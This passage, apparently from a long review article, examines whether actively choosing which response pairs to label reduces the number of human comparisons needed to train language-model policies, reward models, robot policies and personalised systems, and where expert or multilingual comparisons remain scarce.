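Oh and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. Their judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model that is easy to fool, to GPT-5. They measured each policy's win rate, which is how often the judge preferred it to the starting model. Across the 27 combinations of task, model and judge in their results, random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection won all six comparisons that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rates were 54.7% for random selection and 49.0% for active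 selection, so the actively trained policy was no better than the starting model.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with the two-stage rule, 20.2 times the 8.95 seconds it took with random selection. On a processor that costs $2 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 10 cents. Even if a cycle produced only one label, that would add little to the price of a human comparison at $1 or more, but it is over ten times the price of an AI label. For a team that pays people, the possible delay to training is a bigger concern than the processor cost.

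### A fragile model and a few failed runs

The researchers found one possible use for active selection, which was preventing training failures. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from a safety reward model called Beaver. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, even though the win rate had risen above 70%. Because win rates can hide this kind of failure, the team also measured each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

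| Model, task and judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Skywork | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-2B, instructions, Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection prevented large losses in the first two rows, but it made no difference in the fourth and did much worse than random choice in the fifth. Each average comes from three runs. In the first row, the random runs vary about as much as they would if one had collapsed and the other two were fine. The evidence for greater stability therefore depends on very few failures, and a simpler precaution, such as stopping a run when its benchmark scores fall, might have worked as well.

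### What produced the tenfold saving?

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. Their best method handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the winner of each pair. They all share one large network and differ only in small added networks called heads, so the whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.
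3. The program sends the pair with the highest variance across the 100 predictions for labelling.
4. The reward model and the policy each learn a little from the new labels, and the program moves on to the next 64 prompts.

This is Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule, but with 100 heads instead of three models. Each head contains a second small network with fixed random weights, which keeps the heads' predictions different from one another where there are few labels.

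One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A person would learn nothing useful from comparing the first two, but a random draw could easily pick them.

The saving of more than tenfold is relative to offline training, where all the labels cover responses from the starting model, so it includes the benefit of fresh labels as well as selection. Comparing the method with the team's online baseline helps separate the two. The baseline also updates after every 64 labels and draws 16 responses to each prompt, but it chooses two of them at random for labelling. It has a simpler reward head, though the team found that the more complex kind didn't help the other methods.

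The researchers plot the results of both versions and conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains, but they don't quantify either. The two gains multiply. If the online baseline needed 50,000 labels to match 200,000 offline ones, online learning would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5. If it needed only 25,000, the factors would be 8 and 1.25, and selection would save only a fifth of those labels.

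The online baseline was also stronger than most. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. The improvement from this change counts as part of the gain from online training.

The labels in these experiments were simulated. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, assigned each pair a preference probability, and the program used it to draw a winner at random. This made the labels noisy, but it did not simulate fatigue or confusion over odd pairs. The same reward model judged the final policies.

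The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The team fitted this curve to the win rates of both methods:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The fitted curves imply that one million labels with the new method would match one billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as the team used in its actual comparison. The prediction depends heavily on b. The gain rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold.

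### A direct comparison with random pairs

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did measure the effect of active selection. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. The baseline learned from random pairs of responses, and a simulator again supplied the labels.

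The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one reward function at random from an ensemble and picks the response that function scores highest. It then draws another function and picks a response the same way, repeating this second draw if the two responses are the same. Both responses in the pair therefore have a real chance of being the best. This rule needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

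Random pairs are a weak baseline for this task. The final answer is the top response out of 100, but a random pair has only about a 10% chance of including one of the top five. Most of the baseline's labels therefore compared responses the system would never give.

The rule that Asghari's team later used, picking the pair with the most disagreement, did well at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule wasted labels on responses already known to be poor. That may have mattered less in 2026 because the policy was learning too, and an improving policy writes fewer poor responses.

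### Useful labels and useful text

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses in one system. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response, an ensemble estimated each response's quality, and a selection rule picked two for an AI judge to label. The team then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each model's gain over the starting model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's score is an average over four tests, and the reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2.

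| How the pair was chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two rules that look for a large gap in quality were new. DRTS draws two plausible reward functions and takes the response that the first scores highest and the one that the second scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. About half of DRTS's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. On the other three tests, the average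 gain was 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random selection.

The older rules for finding uncertain pairs or the best response produced worse policies than random selection did. Double Thompson sampling tended to pick two strong answers, and DPO learned little from the small difference between them. The reward model scored 0.019 higher with the greatest-uncertainty rule than with random selection, but the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

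The method in the last row uses no labels. For every prompt, it pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's is better. This produced the best DPO policy in the table and the worst reward model. If a policy can learn so much from pairs that nobody judged, much of the benefit of a large gap must come from the text of the responses. A person's verdict on such a pair is easy to predict, so it adds little. These pairs could save a team money on labels, but they don't show which labels are worth paying a specialist for.

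The pairs without labels also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while the two new rules stayed among the best. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only on large datasets. Searching for better pairs also takes computing time, since 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts add up to 1.8 million.

### Half the labels, with the model's own guesses

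Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, used a simpler rule on an existing dataset of about 62,000 pairs. If the policy's scores for two responses differ by more than 1.5 (a predicted win chance of about 82%), the program uses the policy's prediction as the label. Otherwise it obtains a real label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 57.29 on six benchmarks.

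| Training method | Real labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on the whole dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Plain DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selected labels plus the policy's own | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected labels only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Plain DPO was already within 0.06 points of its final score with 35,700 labels, so the real saving is smaller than the almost half that the third row suggests. Selection alone brought no gain over plain DPO (last row), so the improvement came from the policy's own labels. Almost all of it was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the other five benchmarks, the full method averages 61.7, compared with 62.0 for plain DPO on the whole dataset.

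Lin and colleagues found a clearer benefit in online DPO. Their method computes how training on each pair would change the policy's weights, and favours pairs whose changes differ from those of pairs already chosen. In each round, it selected 50 of 3,000 pairs. They tested it on Reddit summaries and answers to questions, with models of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The resulting policies generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs.

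On summaries with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the methods performed about equally. The researchers expect smaller differences between selection rules with larger models and noisier data. A reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final responses, on only 100 prompts per task.

### Human labels and a simple reward model

Zhao and Jun tested selection on real human choices, from Anthropic's public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Their program tries to find out which response wins in every pair, so it ignores pairs where the winner is already clear. It scores each pair like this:

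remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 with a margin of error of 1.5. The gap could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, so the first response almost certainly wins, and the pair scores −0.5. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 and a margin of error of 0.8. Either response could win, so it scores 0.6 and goes to the labeller first, although we know its gap more precisely.

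The researchers prove that their selection rule can save many labels in a simple case, where every pair has to be learned separately and all but one have a clear winner. With d pairs and a gap of ε in the close one, spreading the labels evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a mistake about a pair this close hardly matters to most users.

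On the human data, reward models trained with the rule predicted unseen choices more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than those trained with random selection or four other rules. They also picked better responses out of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the differences could be chance. The learner was only a single layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy and leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

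### Why the results conflict

| Study | Selection rule | What learns | Compared with | Source of labels | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | High entropy, then large reward margin | Policy, online DPO | Random pairs | AI judges | 1.7–7 billion |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement among 100 heads | Reward model and policy, online | Offline training, and random pairs online | Simulated | 9 billion |
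| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two likely best responses | Reward model | Random pairs | Simulated | Gemini Nano |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large predicted gap | Policy with DPO, and a reward model | Random pairs | AI judge | 8 billion |
| Lin and colleagues | Unusual effect on the weights | Policy, online DPO | Random pairs | Reward model | 2–7 billion |
| Ji and colleagues | Small reward gap | Policy with DPO | All labels, or a similar number | Existing dataset | 7 billion |
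| Zhao and Jun | Winner still unclear | Reward layer only | Random pairs | People | 2 billion |

Part of the conflict may come from the baselines. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, while the tenfold saving in Asghari's paper is relative to an offline method. If most of that saving came from learning online, the two results conflict much less than they seem to.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strong priors of modern models, which leave little for selection to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari's model was larger than any of theirs and was also pretrained. But some of their tests had little room for improvement. With GPT-5 as the judge, random selection reached a win rate of only 54.7%, where 50% means no progress. Shin and colleagues found the same problem in robot tests where the reward hardly affected the result.

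The most likely explanation is the difference between training a reward model and using DPO. DPO trains the policy on exactly the pairs that get labels, so each pair needs both an informative label and good training text. Melikidze's results suggest that the pairs with informative labels are not the pairs with good training text. Asghari's method can choose pairs for labeling and pairs for training separately. It collects labels for the pairs on which its reward heads disagree, and trains the policy on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest, including responses to 64 additional prompts that get no labels. The team also tried updating the policy without a reward model and found that this was not competitive.

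This doesn't explain why Oh's rule failed, since that rule also looks for large gaps. The reason may be where the responses came from. Melikidze's responses came from 30 models of very different ability, so a large predicted gap usually meant a real difference in quality. Oh's all came from the same policy, and the rule measured the gap by how far training had changed each response's probability, which may not reflect quality well. Lin's rule worked better under similar conditions, so the results of one rule shouldn't count against active selection in general. Oh and colleagues list their use of a single rule as a limitation of their study.

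### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would change one of these factors at a time. It could start with a 9-billion-parameter model that writes 16 responses to each prompt, and compare random selection with selection by disagreement and by large predicted gap. The data selected by each rule would train one policy through a reward model and another with online DPO. Five runs of each combination would make 30 in total, which is affordable if the labels are simulated. The test should measure how many randomly selected labels it takes to match a given number of actively selected ones. A second set of runs could draw the responses from many different models.

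The best rule would then have to beat random selection with human labels. Three runs of each method, with 10,000 labels per run, would take 60,000 labels and cost $60,000 to $600,000 at Lambert's 2026 prices. Other people would compare the final policies, and 2,500 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The team should also have two people label samples of selected and random pairs, to see whether they agree less on the selected ones.

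If selecting by disagreement beats random choice with a reward model but loses to it with DPO, the learner explains most of the conflict between results. If random choice does as well with both, Asghari's saving probably came mainly from learning online. If the advantage appears only when many models write the responses, it depends on the variety of the pool. And if active selection beats random choice with simulated labels but not with human ones, most of the savings reported so far won't carry over to human labeling.

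## Where are human comparisons still scarce?

Pretrained models, large labelling budgets and cheap AI judges seem to explain why chatbot developers depend less on human comparisons than before. If so, comparisons should still be scarce wherever one of the three is missing. Robots have long lacked a pretrained model as useful as a chatbot's. When a system has to learn one particular user's preferences, a larger budget can't buy more of that user's opinions. AI judges are harder to check in specialist fields and less-used languages.

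### Robots that start with some knowledge

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested how many labels a small pretrained model, LIV, could replace in PEBBLE, the 2021 robot method. The tests used eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, closing a drawer and pressing a button. LIV measures how well a picture matches an instruction such as "open the door". Adding up its scores over each of two clips gives a guess about which clip is better.

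LIV's guesses alone were too noisy to train a working policy. The program therefore treated them much as RLTHF treats AI labels. It kept or reversed the clear cases and sent some of the doubtful ones for accurate labels, which it also used to improve LIV.

On most tasks, this took half as many accurate labels as PEBBLE needed for the same success rate, and for opening a drawer it took 80% fewer. The reduction rose to between 75% and 90% when the team started with a version of LIV already adapted to a related task. In the best case, 2,500 labels were enough instead of 25,000. At five seconds per label, that is about three and a half hours of labeling instead of 35.

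Active selection contributed to the saving, since the policy did worse when the team had random pairs labelled instead of uncertain ones. Even then, the policy could beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels, so LIV's guesses were useful without active selection.

The paper reports no tests with human labellers, who may judge behaviour differently from how a program scores it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy.

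In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a single reward model for many robots and tasks by training a 4-billion-parameter text and video model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Nobody had to compare the recordings, because a program made the pairs by matching a success with a failure, matching recordings of two different tasks, or playing part of a recording backwards.

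On a real robot arm, practising with this reward model raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. A person only had to put the objects back between attempts. The pretrained model also scored 0.64 at ranking recordings from unfamiliar settings, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. A network trained without that pretrained start scored 0.01, but it was also much smaller, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

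AI models are still unreliable judges of robots. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models pairs of recordings and checked whether they gave a higher score to the one in which the robot got further with a task. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right on 61% to 76% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Two smaller models trained specifically on robot recordings were right on 82% and 86%, but the test recordings came from the same sources as their training data.

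Small changes in the wording of instructions also affected the scores. A model could rate a recording as a failure for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and as a success for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". With heavier rewording, some general-purpose models gave contradictory ratings on more than half of the recordings, compared with about a tenth for the two specialised models. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

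### What the robot's owner wants

When a robot carries coffee near someone's laptop, even a perfect check that the coffee arrived can't show how far from the laptop that person wants the cup kept. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this kind of preference. Its program first learns from demonstrations, but people rarely pay attention to everything while demonstrating. Someone may keep the cup upright but forget about the laptop, and the program then wrongly treats the laptop as unimportant.

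The researchers corrected these starting beliefs before asking any questions. They kept the beliefs about features the person had handled carefully, discarded those about the neglected features, and assumed that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, had weights near zero. In simulation, this improved the result by 13% after five questions, compared with standard active selection that started from the uncorrected beliefs. Aiming the questions at the neglected features without correcting the beliefs worked less well.

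Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Correcting the beliefs helped significantly, and so did telling people which feature to watch. The program chose its questions by information gain in every condition, so the study shows the value of a better prior and clearer questions, but not the value of choosing questions this way. The team also told the program which feature the demonstrations had neglected. A real system would have to work this out and would sometimes get it wrong.

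In the *CRED* user study, 25 participants answered six questions per task. On a navigation task, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for a method that picked questions from a set of random movements. On a tabletop task, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.75, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both methods selected informative questions, so this study doesn't compare selection with random choice either. In both studies, the researchers told participants what to value in the robot's behavior. People may answer less consistently when they have to work out their own preferences.

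Getting more information from each pair can also help. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people judge two recordings separately on speed, hygiene or any other quality they named. If one robot touches the toast with its gripper and the other drops it, a single overall label doesn't show what was wrong with each attempt. For the toast task, 295 pairs produced about 1,477 judgements. Across four tasks on real robots, the resulting policies did 38 percentage points better than the next-best method, with 20 attempts per method. This gain came from richer labels and a policy that could use them, without active selection.

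Plenty of people could do the labelling for ordinary robot tasks. The owner's patience is scarce, and so are AI judges that can be trusted without correction.

### One user, a few answers

Comparisons are still scarce when a system has to learn one person's preferences, because hiring more labellers doesn't provide more answers from that person. Suppose a user asks what to cook for dinner and a chatbot writes 20 suggestions. Identifying the favourite takes about 4.3 bits of information, and each comparison provides at most one bit, so the user has to make at least five. If a comparison reveals nothing about the other suggestions, it eliminates only the loser, so the user has to make 19, which few users would put up with.

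Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, describe a way to get closer to the lower number. They represent each response as a list of numbers and assume that the user's score is a weighted sum of them. A user who prefers lentil curry to steak has then also said something about the other vegetarian dishes. The method works like this:

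1. Estimate the user's weights from the answers so far, and find the response with the highest score.
2. Among all the weights that still fit the answers, look for the response that could beat the first one by the most.
3. Ask the user to compare the two, and discard the weights that contradict the answer.
4. Stop when no remaining weights would give another response a meaningful lead.

The researchers tested this on questions about food, travel and images, with 20 to 40 responses to choose from. They report that a few comparisons were enough for both simulated and real users. The method is fast partly because it treats every answer as correct. In a simulated example with two weights, it narrowed the range of possible weights much faster than a version that allowed for mistakes. That example compares two ways of using the answers, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions helped.

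Treating every answer as correct also means that one careless click can eliminate the right weights, as with plain halving in the passenger example.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), the user picks a favourite from several options. This can provide more information per answer than a comparison of two, but the user has to look at more options.

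A system can also learn from other people's answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) starts with earlier users' comparisons of screen designs. A new user compares a few pairs, chosen by expected information gain, and the program estimates which earlier users have similar taste. Suppose the new user picks a crowded screen over a sparse one, and that two earlier users, Ana and Ben, would make that choice 90% and 30% of the time. If both seemed equally good matches before, the program now gives Ana's opinions three times as much weight as Ben's.

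*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) presents a method that also learns from earlier users, but asks the new user about one criterion at a time, such as how much detail they want. Paying other people to complete full preference profiles helps, but those profiles can't replace the answers of a user whose taste is unlike anyone else's.

Sometimes the user may not have to compare anything. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that needed no comparisons from the user picked the best of 64 responses about as well as the strongest method that had learned from each user's own comparisons. The language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the responses, which probably accounted for most of the personalisation. Replacing one user's learned preferences with another's changed almost nothing in this test. The test measured how closely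 the chosen response matched what the user had written, not which response the user liked.

### Lawyers, doctors and small languages

*JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of AI-written work on 30 legal tasks from 51 lawyers, an average of 30 each. The lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large law firms and took part for free through the firms' pro bono programmes. A data company, Snorkel AI, recruited the other 40. At the civil rights attorney's $100 per comparison, a set that size would cost $153,000.

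Expert labels aren't always expensive, however. *Metric Match* (2026) prices an oncologist at up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. But *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per case, and *LexPilot* (2026) hired two law graduates with master's degrees through a Chinese data service for $15 an hour. They each took 15 hours to check whether 800 requests for legal advice were complete, or about 28 cents per check. That is within the $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison that Liu and colleagues estimated for their trained annotators. The cost depends on the country, the expert's seniority and above all the time each judgement takes.

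People qualified to make the comparisons may still be scarce. ProMedical had a panel of ten physicians, and when two annotators disagreed about a preference, a third, senior physician had to decide, so the hardest cases use the most expert time.

For this reason, choosing the right annotator may matter more than choosing the right pair. *A Statistical Perspective* describes methods that also choose which annotator to ask, based on expertise. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), a doctor's time costs five times as much as a junior researcher's. If the doctor gets 5% of labels wrong and the junior researcher 25%, the noise formula makes one of the doctor's labels worth about 3.2 of the junior's, so the junior is better value. On difficult cases where the junior gets 40% wrong, the doctor's label is worth about 20 of the junior's, which justifies the higher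 price.

There is less evidence that carefully choosing which pairs experts compare saves them time. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) includes a case study on planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, but it used simulation to compare its selection rule with random sampling.

AI judges could relieve the shortage if they were reliable enough. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared models with human experts on five datasets from finance, law and biomedicine, and found a notable gap. Models have improved a lot since, so the gap may be smaller now.

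In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric for each task, a model scores the responses where no simple rule can, and an annotator checks each resulting pair. The dataset keeps only the pairs on which the annotator agrees with the automatic preference. This makes its labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases the automatic judge got wrong, where an expert's label is most useful.

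Developers often don't know how good an AI judge is in less-used languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a project that translated a test into Arabic but relied on evidence from English that the judge was accurate. The paper recommends having people evaluate at least a small sample in each language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) likewise concludes that developers need to check the judge and the prompt separately for each language.

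If a judge agrees with people about 78% of the time, a team can measure that agreement to within about 4 percentage points using 400 random comparisons. Doing this for 50 languages takes 20,000 comparisons, which would cost $20,000 at Lambert's lower price of $1 each. A large company can easily afford that, but finding qualified speakers of all 50 languages is probably harder. Active selection is also risky here, because a sample of difficult pairs would make the judge look worse than it is unless the team corrected for how it chose them.

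### How well the three explanations hold up

The robot experiments support the idea that pretrained models reduced the need for labels. Robots needed far fewer new comparisons when they built on a pretrained model, and correcting a misleading prior helped even when the selection rule stayed the same. But LIV both supplied prior knowledge and acted as a judge, so the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two roles. Liang's comparison with a network that lacked the pretrained model is better evidence that the prior itself helped.

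Personalization partly supports the budget explanation. A larger budget can pay for other people's answers, which make each of a user's own answers more informative, but it can't make that user answer more questions. For expert work, a budget helps only if there are enough qualified people to hire, so a company that can afford $100 per comparison may still have to wait for the right specialist.

The evidence on AI judges is more mixed. LIV was too unreliable to train a robot by itself, but it at least halved the number of accurate labels needed once the program could get some of LIV's mistakes corrected. An AI judge can therefore save labels without being as good as a person. But somebody has to correct its mistakes, and that is hardest to arrange in a language or speciality with few qualified labellers.
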